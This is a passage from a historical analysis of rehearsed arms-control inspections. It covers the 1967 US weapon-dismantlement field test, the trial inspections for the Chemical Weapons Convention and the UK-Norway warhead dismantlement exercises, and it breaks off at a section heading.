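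The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called a 4 percent detection rate a substantial risk for the evader. If each act of tampering carried an independent 4 percent chance of discovery, a host that tampered 20 times would have a better than even chance of being caught at least once. But the chances were not independent, because the host learned from its failures, and the agency admitted that its methods were simple compared with what a host could do.

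At Oak Ridge, a team got credit only if it accused the host over the right sample and named the right method, so the scoring may have missed some justified suspicions. The summary volume does not give the number of false accusations among the 317 honest operations, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with the 4 percent.

The professional scientists worked at the Oak Ridge plant and specialised in the three kinds of analysis used in the test. They took longer over each sample than the officers, partly because they were listing ways someone could deceive them. They still detected none of the 12 cases of tampering. This suggests that expertise gives little protection when the host controls the instruments, but 12 cases are too few to prove that the scientists were worse than the officers. A team that detects 4 percent of tampering would miss all 12 about six times in ten. Keeping custody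 of the samples in the special exercises didn't help the inspectors much either.

The laboratory specialists met afterwards and agreed that a host could probably overstate the uranium-235 by about 5 percent before skilled analysts would notice. On a transfer of 40,000 kilograms, this would let the host keep nearly two tonnes. The agency advised that inspectors have their own laboratory or send samples to one their government controlled.

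The plutonium exercise was less realistic. The plutonium was already so pure that the host could only make it look less pure, which a real cheater would have no reason to do in a deal where it wants to appear generous. The exercise did still test whether inspectors would notice tampering.

Inspectors also tried the much simpler check of comparing the weight of the weapons that went in with the weight of everything that came out. Three of the four teams that followed the first batch found about 70 pounds missing, while the fourth found 591 pounds too many. The largest discrepancy in the test, 800 pounds, was only about 3 percent of the weight of a batch but almost as much as all the fissile material in it, so a host could have kept most of that material within the margin of error. Some scales were inaccurate, the largest bombs did not fit on the ones at Pantex, an unknown amount of material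 went up the chimney during smelting, and inspectors made mistakes converting kilograms to pounds.

### What the host gave away

The number of classified items exposed rose from 34 at the lowest access level to 112 at the highest. These totals include duplicates, because inspectors could learn some facts in more than one place. Without duplicates, the totals were 33 and 60.

At the lowest level, walking through the buildings exposed 21 of the 34 secrets, and looking at the weapons exposed only 2. Examining the weapons exposed 4 secrets with open doors, 6 with radiation instruments and 58 with X-ray plates. The plates account for the entire jump in the total from 60 to 112. Little of the earlier rise from 41 to 60 came from the radiation instruments. Most of it came from letting inspectors see explosives before the burning and look more closely at other parts.

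The inspectors recorded only 56 percent of the classified items in front of them, even when the analysts counted photographs and sketches whose meaning the inspectors had missed. Inspectors with Polaroid cameras recorded more. A foreign team might do better than the American officers because it could show its pictures to weapon designers at home.

The hosts had not tried to protect these secrets, because the testers wanted to know how much would leak. Under a treaty the hosts would protect them, so the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated how many items a purpose-built facility would expose. Workers there would use universal tools that did not reveal the shape of any particular weapon. They would also clean the rooms thoroughly, cover revealing features on the weapons, smelt or crush the remaining parts, and blend uranium of different enrichments.

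| Access level | Items exposed in 1967 | Estimate for a purpose-built facility | Value of the information to a foreign country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside view | 34 | 1 | 9 |
| Open doors | 41 | 3 | 18 |
| Radiation instruments | 60 | 5 | 27 |
| X-ray plates | 112 | 59 | 97 |
| Full access (on paper only) | no figure | no figure | 445 |

The new building would help a great deal at the lower levels but much less with X-ray plates, because the remaining secrets are inside the weapons. A negotiator who looked only at the counts would probably choose the radiation instruments. Inspectors scored 45 points with them in the field, and their use in the new building would expose 5 items. Adding the X-ray plates would raise the score by 12 points and expose 54 more items.

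But this bargain may be less favorable than it looks. The inspectors scored 45 points in plants that protected nothing, and some of the protections could also hide signs of cheating. For example, a cover meant to hide a revealing antenna would also hide the fact that the antenna was missing. In a memorandum that the Federation of American Scientists has published, AEC staff also warned that even a portable Geiger counter revealed extremely sensitive information about some thermonuclear weapons.

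The last column of the table shows the value of the secrets at each level, not their number. The agency asked anonymous experts how much the information would be worth to a nuclear power such as the Soviet Union and to a country without nuclear weapons such as Sweden, and averaged their scores. The scores have no unit, and some experts gave full access extremely high scores, which pulled up the average. (Von Hippel mistook the 445 for a number of secret items.) Still, every call was correct at only one level, and the experts valued the information at that level by far the most.

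The experts also thought a foreign observer would learn more from closely examining the outside of many weapons than from finding out where the radioactive material was. A facility that exposed only one classified item might therefore still reveal a lot.

If secrecy was the priority, the agency recommended that inspectors view the weapons from the outside at a special facility, and it accepted that they would then have very little confidence that the weapons were real. Reasonable certainty would require complete access. For anything in between, policymakers would have to decide how much secret information to reveal in exchange for greater certainty.

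The choice remained difficult for decades. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoE on Verifiable Dismantlement of Nuclear Warheads*, a Clinton-era Department of Energy study listed ten types of monitoring that governments could combine depending on how much confidence they wanted. Information barriers were a later attempt to avoid the trade-off. The Federation's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes proposals from 2014 and 2016 to compare or check warheads without revealing their design.

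### Was the field test worth running?

The AEC's disarmament staff had doubted the value of the field test from the start because, in their technical judgement, it would produce few if any unexpected results. In a memorandum of 21 November 1967, a month after the field work ended, they wrote that nothing since had changed their minds.

They had a point, since everyone expected more access to help inspectors and expose more secrets, and the planners' predictions for the fakes were within 15 percentage points of the results at every level of access. The main recommendation was not new either. The test concept already envisaged a single special facility, and the AEC had studied its design in 1966, before the inspectors arrived.

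Inspectors at Pantex worked out some surprising details about the weapons. They looked into empty shipping containers and correctly deduced the dimensions of the nuclear cores that belonged in them. They also deduced that some of the weapons used gas to boost the explosion. The hosts had left the containers in view on purpose, like everything else, so this does not prove that they would have been careless under a treaty. But official rules treated an empty container as unclassified when it was away from a weapon, so a host who followed the rules would have had no reason to cover it.

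Another team collected a tiny sample of radioactive material in a work area the plant had already cleaned, and laboratory analysis of the sample revealed a classified fact. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out that an inspector could carry such dust out on shoes or clothing without the escorts noticing. Without a field trial, a planner might have thought of this risk but would have had trouble guessing whether ordinary cleaning would prevent it.

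The organisers also learned how to run such a test. In some joint training sessions, controllers asked about the fakes and the evasion plans, which the organisers could not discuss in front of the inspectors. They later recommended training the two groups separately. The technician's careless remark showed that a host, including a real cheater, has to brief everyone who might say something revealing. The agency concluded that nobody can anticipate every problem. This is a fair answer to the AEC staff's claim, but it does little to show whether what the test revealed was worth the cost.

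The staff also objected that inspectors did not need to know whether the weapons were real. The proposal came with an agreed halt to the production of fissile material for weapons. According to the memorandum, the government had decided that what the host dismantled would not matter, so long as it handed over the agreed amount of material. If a host put uranium into a fake bomb and inspectors then took custody of the uranium, the host could no longer make a weapon with it.

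This argument makes the fakes mostly irrelevant, but it relies entirely on the laboratory, where inspectors missed 180 of the 187 deceptions. Inspectors could solve much of this problem with their own laboratory, which a host could accept far more easily than X-rays of its warheads. The argument also depends on how much spare uranium the host has, since a country with a large reserve could hand over the agreed amount and keep all its bombs. That is hard to reconcile with Goldberg's reason for offering to destroy weapons, which was to answer the complaint that a transfer of uranium was not disarmament.

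It would not work for a treaty that limits the number of warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) argues that any future agreement to reduce entire warhead stockpiles will require inspectors to monitor warheads directly, which they cannot do with the methods of past treaties. Under such an agreement, a host that delivered the right amount of uranium but kept its bombs would be in violation, so inspectors would again have to tell a real warhead from a Hawk.

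## How did trial inspections shape the Chemical Weapons Convention?

From about 1988, governments negotiating a ban on chemical weapons held trial inspections at their own chemical plants and military bases and shared the results. They found that a host could let inspectors into even very secret sites and still protect its secrets, an approach the treaty adopted as managed access. They learned much less about whether inspectors would catch a cheat, because the hosts usually seem to have been honest.

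### Why the negotiators wanted trials

The negotiators met at the 40-state Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In 1984 George Bush, then the American vice-president, presented a draft treaty there in person. It allowed challenge inspections that no state could refuse, at any time and in any place. Smithson recalled in *Still Rudderless*, a review of the treaty's first two years, that the proposal shocked other governments. Arms control at the time relied on satellites and spies, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not begin even routine inspections of each other's missile sites until 1988.

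Companies and armed forces feared what inspectors might learn. Greco (1991) wrote in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that the treaty could pose a greater risk to confidential information than any previous arms control agreement. IAEA inspectors keep account of only three materials (uranium, plutonium and thorium), whose radioactivity makes them easier to detect. Chemical inspectors would have to look for a great many substances, including some ordinary industrial products, and would need access to many more factories.

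The Canadian Government's *Systems Study of an International Verification Organization on Chemical Weapons* (1987) listed the skills and staff that an inspectorate would need, but concluded that the resources would be very hard to estimate without trial inspections at existing sites.

In September 1988 the negotiators circulated a working paper as a common guide to trial inspections. Each government would apply the current draft of the treaty (the "rolling text") to a domestic plant to find out whether the rules gave inspectors practical criteria. West Germany followed the guide, and its report covered, in order, the site and the chemical, the preparatory visit, the inspection and its results, and problems with the draft. Reports in a similar order made it easier to compare plants in different countries.

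The chairman of the consultations on these trials wrote a final report in June 1989, the UN's *National trial inspections* (1989), but governments kept holding trial inspections. The Conference on Disarmament's list of documents (1990) contains 17 papers on them from 12 states in that year's session. The British paper covered six inspections, so the papers covered at least 22 in total if each of the others covered at least one.

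Seven of the 17 papers, from Austria, Canada, Egypt, France, India and Yugoslavia, were about routine inspections of declared plants. The other ten, from Britain, Czechoslovakia, France, the Netherlands, the Soviet Union and the two German states, were about challenge inspections. The Soviet Union, which had refused international inspectors on its territory in the 1960s, tried a challenge inspection at one of its own military sites. France reported a second trial of this kind to the Conference on Disarmament in February 1991.

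### A German chemical plant

The treaty's Schedule 1 lists chemical weapons and their closest ingredients, and its Schedule 2 lists chemicals that have some civilian uses but could also help to make weapons. On 9 February 1989, five West German government experts, acting as an international inspectorate, visited a plant that made a Schedule 2 chemical for use in medicines, resins and pigments. According to their report (Conference on Disarmament, 1989), they had one day to check that the company had declared its production correctly and was not making any Schedule 1 chemicals.

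The site was a hard case because the same equipment also made about 30 other products. It made the declared chemical for only a few weeks a year, at about a tenth of its potential output, which would have left a dishonest company plenty of spare capacity and time. Workers could also switch it to another product within a week.

The inspectors had visited two weeks earlier to agree on the boundaries of the inspection, where they could take samples and which documents they could read. On the day, they compared how much raw material the company had bought with how much product it had made, using conversion factors from the scientific literature. They also checked receipts, weight cards, sales lists and one storage tank. The company covered the names of its suppliers and customers and the temperatures and pressures it used, and kept the most confidential papers locked up at the plant.

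The inspectors combined all their samples into one so that they could look for weapons chemicals without learning the company's recipes. They tested the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, and most other chemical weapons contain at least one of the other four. According to the management, none of the plant's own substances contained any of the five, so a positive result would have needed explaining. The tests were all negative, and the declared quantities matched the records within the margin of error.

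The experts concluded that a large company could hardly falsify its figures to any significant degree, because so many of its documents depend on each other. This is plausible, but the report mentions no planted violation that would have tested it. The experts admitted that the argument did not apply to small firms, and that a company could make the same chemical elsewhere in a large complex, where the inspectors had not looked.

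The laboratory work deserves similar caution because, although the inspectors watched the analyses constantly, the analyses took place in the company's own laboratories. In the American test of 1967, inspectors in the same position missed 180 of 187 deceptions.

### Six hours at an ammunition depot

In August 1989 West Germany held a trial challenge inspection at an air force ammunition depot of about 150 hectares. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) describes a team of five: two chemical weapons specialists, an expert on how depots work and two safety experts. Another officer played the observer from the accusing state. Depot staff had known about the inspection for a few days.

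The commander briefed the inspectors, who then questioned him and his staff in quick succession. The official escort considered questions about guards and manpower irrelevant and refused to answer them. The inspectors had the depot close every gate but one, toured the site by bus and marked on a plan the places they wanted to see.

The inspectors spent little time on the ammunition itself. Most of their evidence came from what they called secondary indicators, things that a depot with chemical weapons would probably have and an ordinary one would not. They looked at the medical station, the workshops, the scrapyard, the staff's protective clothing and the treatment of liquid waste, and checked for stunted plants. In the ammunition area they entered a repair unit, a goods unit and two stores. They stopped after about six hours because they did not expect to learn anything more.

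West Germany concluded that such an inspection could dispel the suspicion of chemical weapons "with sufficient certainty" without revealing secrets. The administrative buildings were surprisingly informative, which was useful because they are also among the easiest places for a host to open.

But the conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The report mentions no planted violation, so the inspectors were presumably right to think well of the depot, but they might have thought the same of a depot that was hiding something. A host that cared little for its workers could store chemical shells without a special medical station or protective suits. The inspectors also entered only four of about 35 buildings in the ammunition area. If the host had hidden shells in one of the 35, inspectors choosing four at random would have had about a one-in-nine chance of entering the right building.

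Some of the ammunition was in sealed containers, which the inspectors did not open. In a demonstration, their experts explained how to use X-rays or a stethoscope to tell a shell full of liquid from one full of explosive, but they did not test these methods. West Germany recommended practical trials of the equipment and sample analysis to find out how much time and effort they would take.

### Britain's practice challenge inspections

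Britain held practice inspections at some of its most sensitive sites. In November 1990 the defence minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament that his ministry and the Foreign Office had completed six practice challenge inspections at government sites in two years (Hansard (1990)). He claimed that Britain had been the first country to do practical work on challenge inspections. The inspections were meant to test whether Britain could show that it was obeying the treaty while protecting its national security, and to provide lessons for the negotiators. Hamilton did not mention inspectors catching a cheat, but one of the six inspections may still have included a planted violation.

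These hosts worried about revealing secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. An inspector looking for nerve gas might see a new radar, a codebook or part of a nuclear weapon, and might come from a country that wanted to know about it. A host would look guilty if it refused entry, but giving inspectors full access could expose those secrets.

One answer was shrouding, or covering secret objects, which was not new. According to Greco, the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles already required a host to show that a covered object was not a banned missile, for example by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors measure it. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, escorts could keep inspectors out of any container less than two metres long, wide or high, since a tank would not fit inside. Size is much less useful for ruling out chemical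 weapons, because a few drums of nerve agent would fit in a cupboard.

The British also used random selection, letting inspectors pick a limited number of rooms. Suppose a hypothetical building has 40 rooms and inspectors may open ten. They would have about a 96 percent chance of finding a stockpile spread across ten rooms, provided they recognised what they saw. If the stockpile fitted in one room, the chance would fall to 25 percent.

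An innocent secret in one room would have the same 25 percent chance of exposure, so random selection alone does not distinguish secrets from violations. It works best when the violation takes up a lot of space and the secrets do not. A host can also shroud its secrets in every room before the inspectors choose.

When inspectors cannot enter a place or see an object, the host might offer alternative evidence, such as safety records, staff interviews or a sample from the drain outside. This evidence is less convincing if the host could have prepared it in advance. Inspectors at the German depot wanted figures for water and energy use. A host could forge these figures, but inspectors could check them against bills, meters and the size of the pipes.

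In July 1990 Britain presented its trial results in Geneva in a 25-page analysis, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990). John Walker of the Foreign Office summarised the lessons of the British trials at Tucker's 2002 workshop. The most important was that a host can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. If the host prepares a secret site carefully, it can allow partial access rather than refuse inspectors entirely or let them see everything.

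Walker also advised hosts to be as open as possible wherever they had no secrets, since this made the inspectors more willing to believe them elsewhere. A host that did not know an answer should find out instead of guessing. Paperwork that domestic law already required, such as safety and environmental records, could prevent much argument.

But in some trials, inspectors also became suspicious of a very helpful host because they felt it was leading them around. This is a problem for the German report, which treated the staff's reactions and willingness to help as early signs of whether they were hiding something. Inspectors who distrust both evasive and eager hosts will accuse some honest people because of their manner, while a dishonest host might avoid suspicion by being moderately helpful.

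Walker advised inspectors to choose their targets early, follow paper trails, look for anomalies and ask the host to explain them. Walker also warned them not to let their equipment dominate the inspection, and to stay alert to possible evasion because important clues were easy to miss. This suggests that inspectors in the trials did miss some, but Tucker's summary gives no detection rate.

### How the lessons entered the treaty

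While governments were running these trials, the idea of a challenge inspection was changing. In *Inspections on Request* (1990), Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote that negotiators had originally seen it as a dramatic last resort. The United States was also reconsidering its own proposal. By 1991, according to Greco, its officials increasingly wanted a limited right to refuse an inspection, mainly because they feared exposing military secrets.

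Managed access was a compromise between the 1984 proposal and a right of refusal. Under the final treaty, a state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, but it can negotiate over how much the inspectors see inside. In its depot report, West Germany had suggested removing or covering papers and maps, switching off computers and protecting classified parts, so that inspectors with a reasonable suspicion could enter a sensitive area. The treaty lists very similar measures and adds the random selection of rooms and buildings.

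Several other problems at the German depot also have a counterpart in the treaty.

| Problem in the depot trial | Rule in the treaty |
|---|---|
| A long briefing by the host could use up the time for inspection | The briefing may last at most three hours and does not count towards the inspection period |
| Closing and watching the exits takes many people | The host must start to record vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country |
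| Nobody had defined the rights of the accusing state's observer | The host decides how much access the observer gets, and the observer may advise the inspectors |

The German trial may not have caused these rules. Other governments probably met the same problems, and parts of the rules may already have been in the draft that the inspectors were testing. But the table shows that even a trial with an honest host can alert inspectors to practical problems that negotiators in Geneva might easily overlook, such as the time it takes to close the gates of a large depot.

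The time limits are a compromise too. The Executive Council has only 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection. The host must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. The two sides may then spend up to 72 hours negotiating the exact boundary, for a total of up to 108 hours.

A host could clear out a laboratory and wash the floor in four and a half days. Under the treaty, inspectors therefore watch the exits while the negotiations continue, so the host would have to smuggle the material past them, destroy it or hide it on the site. The German trial could not test whether this works, because the depot had a few days' warning and nothing to remove.

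Once inside, inspectors have 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. Tucker points out that this includes nights. That limit is still 14 times as long as the inspectors spent at the German depot, but a large chemical complex would have far more to search.

### What did the trials prove?

A sceptic could argue that the trials mostly taught governments how to guard their secrets. States inspected their own sites with their own officials, who had little reason to embarrass their hosts. States could also choose sites that were likely to pass. Without a planted violation, an inspector who overlooked everything would still have been correct to report that nothing was wrong.

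The hosts in the trials also behaved better than real ones sometimes do. Smithson reports that in 1997, soon after the treaty took effect, international inspectors arrived for a visit in the United States with the wrong electrical adapter. American officials would not lend them another or let them buy one at a nearby shop, saying it was not approved equipment. Another time, the Americans rejected some sealed equipment because the wording on the tape did not match the name in the inspectors' papers. These were routine inspections in a country that had helped to write the treaty and had years of experience with inspectors. A government accused of hiding nerve gas would have even more reason to be difficult.

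The dispute was sometimes over substance. American officials, citing safety, did not let the inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent, although industry routinely weighs such containers. They also suggested tagging only two munitions in each store. The two sides settled on three, but Smithson thought that a store with two agents needed at least six. A trial in which a friendly host provides whatever the inspectors ask for would not prepare them for this kind of bargaining.

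Defenders of the trials reasonably reply that the negotiators wanted to know whether the draft rules were workable and whether companies and armies would accept them, since there would be no inspections without their consent. Trials with honest hosts were enough to answer those questions. Greco valued the trials for similar reasons, as preparation for future members and a source of improvements to the text.

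East Germany considered how to detect cheating as well as how to protect secrets. Alongside the report on its first trial challenge inspection, it submitted a paper on inspection methods for chemical plants and another on "memory effects", the traces that chemicals leave in equipment after production has stopped. Finding such traces is one of the few ways to catch a host that has used the days of warning before an inspection to clean up.

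Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find chemical shells, but might find a pattern of anomalies that strongly suggested a violation. A host would have to disguise its waste, accounts, safety equipment and staff's habits, and a mistake in any of them could reveal the violation. This is reasonable, but compliant sites have anomalies too. To know how many anomalies should count as a pattern, inspectors would need to compare compliant sites with sites that violate the treaty.

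The reply therefore justifies holding the trials, but not the German claim that inspectors can dispel suspicion with sufficient certainty. The British conclusion about access is much safer, because a trial can show that a host can let people into a secret building without losing its secrets. The host only has to let inspectors in and check afterwards what they learned, ideally with inspectors who try to learn as much as they can.

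The trials may also have mattered less to the outcome than political change in the Soviet Union. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, argues that this change had a critical influence on the treaty organisation, more than the general wish for a compromise. Practice inspections at British bases would not have produced a treaty if Moscow had kept refusing inspectors, but they gave the negotiators tested rules to offer once it was willing to accept them.

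### Challenge inspections since the treaty took effect

Governments continued to hold trial inspections after the treaty took effect in April 1997. In June 1999 Britain simulated a challenge inspection at a defence site, with inspectors from the treaty organisation (the OPCW) and observers from other countries (Hansard (1999)). Including outsiders was a clear improvement on the early trials because they had less reason to be lenient with the host. The minister called the exercise successful but did not say what would have counted as a failure or whether the host had hidden anything.

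Tucker writes that by 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trials, some of them with the OPCW, but still with small teams.

As of late 2026, no member state appears to have requested a real challenge inspection. In 2002, the experts at Tucker's workshop already considered the first one long overdue, and OPCW (2019) recorded none for 2018. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

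Tucker suggested several reasons for their reluctance. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused state may respond by demanding an inspection in return. Governments might also worry that inspectors would find nothing and so appear to clear a guilty state.

In October 1998 the U.S. Congress passed the act implementing the treaty, with exemptions that Smithson believed would weaken the treaty. One allows the president to refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, a right that the 1984 proposal had ruled out.

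According to Trapp, the OPCW has dealt with suspicions in other ways, through informal clarifications, technical visits, Executive Council decisions and, after the chemical attacks in Syria, special fact-finding missions. Trapp thinks these methods worked well until the Syrian war divided the member states. The methods may have made some challenge inspections unnecessary, but they have also left the managed access rules untested against a state that another member has formally accused. Rehearsals are still the main evidence of how such an inspection would go.

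### Trial visits to biological facilities

Governments tried the same approach for biological weapons, with less success. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, 2006) describes the lack of effective verification as a serious weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. In the 1990s negotiators worked on a protocol to fix this, and several governments held trial visits to vaccine plants and other biological sites. Britain and other supporters of the protocol took the results as evidence that visitors could check what a site had declared without learning its commercial secrets. American officials and drug companies were not convinced, and in July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, believing that its measures would put secrets at risk and would not help to verify compliance. The same equipment can grow germs for a vaccine or a weapon,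 and a host can sterilise it before visitors arrive, so a smooth visit to an honest vaccine plant could not settle the argument. The two sides would have needed trial visits to plants where the host was hiding something, and a count of how often the visitors noticed.

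## What did Britain's warhead dismantlement exercises show?

Between 2002 and 2011, Britain rehearsed inspections of warhead dismantlement with the United States and with Norway. The teams showed that inspectors could follow a sealed container through a weapons plant without seeing inside it, but the inspectors had no way to confirm that it had held a real warhead at the start. As far as the published accounts show, no host was told to cheat, so the exercises did not measure how often inspectors would catch a cheating host.

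### Checking a bomb without learning how to build one

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Article I forbids them to help any other state build nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids the other states to accept such help. Article VI commits all parties to work towards disarmament under "strict and effective international control". If states without nuclear weapons want to take part in that control, their inspectors must be able to confirm that a host state has dismantled a warhead, but they must not learn how to build one in the process.

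More access might not have solved the problem even if the treaty had allowed it. In 1967, X-ray plates exposed many secrets, yet American officers still could not spot more than a third of the fakes.

In 2005 Britain offered to study how to verify warhead dismantlement with a state without nuclear weapons. According to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010), a Norwegian group that reviewed Britain's earlier research complained that it seemed to start from whatever technology was at hand and paid too little attention to people. In early 2007 four Norwegian laboratories agreed to work with the British Ministry of Defence and its Atomic Weapons Establishment. The two governments believed that no nuclear-weapon state had ever tried to collaborate with a non-nuclear one in this field.

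VERTIC, a London organisation that researches verification, was the independent observer. It had helped start the project, and Persbo had co-written the Norwegian review, so it was not entirely detached. But its report describes what went wrong more openly than the governments' own accounts do.

### Torland invites Luvania

The planners invented two countries, the Kingdom of Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and the Republic of Luvania, which had none. Torland declared that it would dismantle its ten remaining Odin bombs and invited Luvania to verify the dismantling of one. The dismantling would be complete once the pit, the bomb's core of fissile material, was in a monitored store.

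Britain and Norway reversed their real positions, with Norway playing Torland, a nuclear power, and Britain playing Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons. The exercises took place at a Norwegian nuclear site and used a mock-up bomb with a radioactive cobalt-60 source in place of plutonium. These precautions kept British secrets out of the exercises. The Norwegians had no warhead designs to give away, so they guarded whatever they thought a nuclear power would guard. Because no real design was at risk, the exercises could not show whether managed access, which Britain and others had tried out for chemical inspections, would protect one.

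On a familiarisation visit in December 2008, the inspectors toured the site and negotiated over what they could measure, seal and photograph. They wanted two safeguards at every point, so that a camera, for example, would cover a door if its seal failed. They also asked to take a radiation reading from the bare bomb, arguing that Torland could otherwise put something else in the container. Torland suspected a ploy and refused. The inspectors then admitted that they had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape. Real inspectors could easily make the same request for the same two reasons, and a host that allowed the reading would also be giving them the longer look.

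Torland's players kept their options open by agreeing to many things only "in principle". So many details remained unsettled that the planners held an extra meeting and sent the players invented minutes of a workshop, but many of the British players did not read them.

### Following the container

The inspectors returned in June 2009 for the monitoring visit. The dismantling took several days and went roughly as follows:

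1. Inspectors swept the empty work area with gamma and neutron monitors to make sure that it held no hidden radioactive material. They then put seals on the inside of the building.
2. The host presented the bomb in a closed container, and the inspectors checked it with an information barrier.
3. Torland's staff took the bomb apart out of sight. Meanwhile, the inspectors monitored every person, tool and container that crossed the boundary, except for sealed containers that Torland had declared to hold the bomb or its parts.
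4. After each stage, the inspectors used the information barrier on the container that supposedly held the pit. They used ordinary detectors on all the others to confirm that they held nothing radioactive.
5. The inspectors sealed the pit's container, and at the end they swept the work area again.

These steps make up a chain of custody, a continuous record showing that nobody has opened or swapped the item between checks. If the room held no radioactive material beforehand or afterwards, and nothing radioactive left it except in the declared container, the core must be in that container.

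The host supplied the seals, so the inspectors needed a way to tell whether someone had replaced one overnight. They put glitter mixed with adhesive on each seal, where it set in a random pattern that would be hard to copy. They photographed each pattern, photographed it again later, and switched rapidly between the two pictures on a screen to make any difference stand out.

The method worked well, but Norway and the United Kingdom listed many practical problems. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. Torland, the host, had shrouded some of its tools, so inspectors could not seal those either, and a shroud could have hidden a shielded box for smuggling out the pit. Torland also had too few staff, so inspectors at times outnumbered their escorts and could take measurements unsupervised, although the two sides had agreed that Torland's staff would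 take every reading.

At one point the inspectors found that someone had disturbed some of the seals. An employee who knew nothing about the exercise had pulled on a door. This was probably the closest the series came to testing how the inspectors handled suspicion, and they avoided a false alarm. But the cameras used to clear the employee were imaginary, so the inspectors had to take the footage on trust.

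In their final report, the inspectors said they had high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, but nothing they had done could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem. A perfect chain of custody proves only that the object in the store is the one that arrived at the gate, and that object could have been a dummy.

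Torland offered redacted papers with the bomb's serial number, dates and signatures, but a host could forge these. Several inspectors thought the chain of custody had started too late. Cliff and colleagues suggested that inspectors take custody when the host removes a warhead from its missile or aircraft. This would make deception riskier, because a host would have to keep dummies on weapons it might need to use.

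Cliff and colleagues were also more cautious than the inspectors. They wrote that the team could have only some confidence that Torland had dismantled a warhead, and that the host's openness had contributed to the inspectors' finding of high confidence.

### Trusting a green light

The information barrier consisted of a germanium detector, which measured the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container, and an electronic unit, which compared them with those of the declared material. The unit could recognise a radioactive isotope because each one emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. It showed a green light if the declared material was present and a red light if there was too little of it or none, then deleted the data.

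British and Norwegian engineers designed the barrier together, and each country built a prototype. The inspectors used the system four times in June 2009 and got a green light each time. The engineers had tested both prototypes beforehand, but the host was honest in the exercise, so these results are weak evidence that inspectors would have got a red light if the host had cheated.

A device that reveals so little is hard to trust. The host worries that it secretly records or transmits the measurements, and the inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to show green regardless of what is in the box. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, calls protecting the host's secrets "certification" and ensuring that inspectors can draw their own conclusions "authentication".

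The two kinds of check interfere with each other. A host will not want to use a device on its warhead after the inspectors have been alone with the device, because they could have added a recorder. The inspectors have similar doubts about a device that was left with the host overnight. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host cannot let the inspectors open the module that processed the data.

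The engineers tried to make the barrier easy to check. They built its electronic unit in modules from ordinary commercial parts. The host could replace modules on request, so that the inspectors could take the old ones away and examine them. Cliff and colleagues also recommended making several copies of the whole device.

Suppose the host makes ten copies of the device. The inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one copy, there is a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors will use it. Otherwise, they will find it among the nine. If the host has rigged two or more, they will find at least one. The host's chance of success is therefore at most one in ten, assuming that the inspectors would recognise a rigged device and that nobody tampers with the chosen one before they use it.

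In the 2009 exercise, the teams authenticated none of the host's equipment and pretended that they had. Cliff and colleagues considered this a gap and pointed out that the hosts had already faked instrument readings in 1967. They also noted that the sensor collects all the secret information before the software filters it, so someone could copy or alter the signal in between.

Even an information barrier that both sides trust reveals little. The 2009 version could detect that the declared material was present, but a host could have put that material in an empty bomb case. Norway and the United Kingdom planned to add checks on the plutonium's grade and mass, though inspectors can check for a minimum mass only if the host is willing to declare one. The two countries expected even an improved barrier to show only that an object was consistent with a nuclear weapon.

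### A less helpful host

The Norwegian site was not high-security, so in December 2010 the teams moved to Britain. They used a low-security building on an Atomic Weapons Establishment site, and the establishment's staff made the building resemble part of a real weapons complex. Britain now played Torland, and Norway played Luvania.

Besides putting security first, the British hosts had to act as if they had little experience of inspections. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors*, the planners knew this would make the exercise more confrontational. They wanted to find out how strict security affects an inspection, and accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied.

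The Norwegian team included former chemical weapons and nuclear inspectors. They expected a full briefing and plans of the building. The hosts refused to provide maps, GPS readings, details of the transport vehicles or any information about how the bomb's container was built. They allowed only four inspectors into the building at a time, for at most 75 minutes. The hosts cited safety rules, but they also liked the limits because a small, short visit was easier to control.

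The Norwegians thought the 75 minutes applied to the room with the container. The hosts meant the whole building, including the area where everyone changed into protective clothing, so the inspectors spent much of their time changing. In a real inspection, a host could cause the same misunderstanding on purpose.

The teams also tried random selection, using seals. The inspectors picked two sets from a batch that the host supplied. They took one set away and destroyed it in testing. The host carried the other in a clear plastic bag while the inspectors watched. But both sides lost sight of the seals at points before they reached the container, and a dishonest host could have swapped them then. The same lapse would defeat the scheme with ten information barriers, even if the inspectors carefully took the other nine apart.

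The inspectors met the formal objectives of the visit, but they had little confidence in what they had learned and could not determine how a host might smuggle material out. The organisers concluded that a cooperative host could help raise confidence. This is plausible, but they could not separate the effect of the host's attitude from everything else that had changed, including the building, the inspectors and the task.

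Neither host was cheating, yet the inspectors were very confident with the friendly host in 2009 and doubtful with the guarded one in 2010. Some of the doubt was sensible, because the inspectors had seen less in 2010. But without an exercise in which a friendly host cheats, it is hard to know how much of the confidence in 2009 came from the evidence and how much from the host's friendliness.

### The argument between Avalonia and Tachonia

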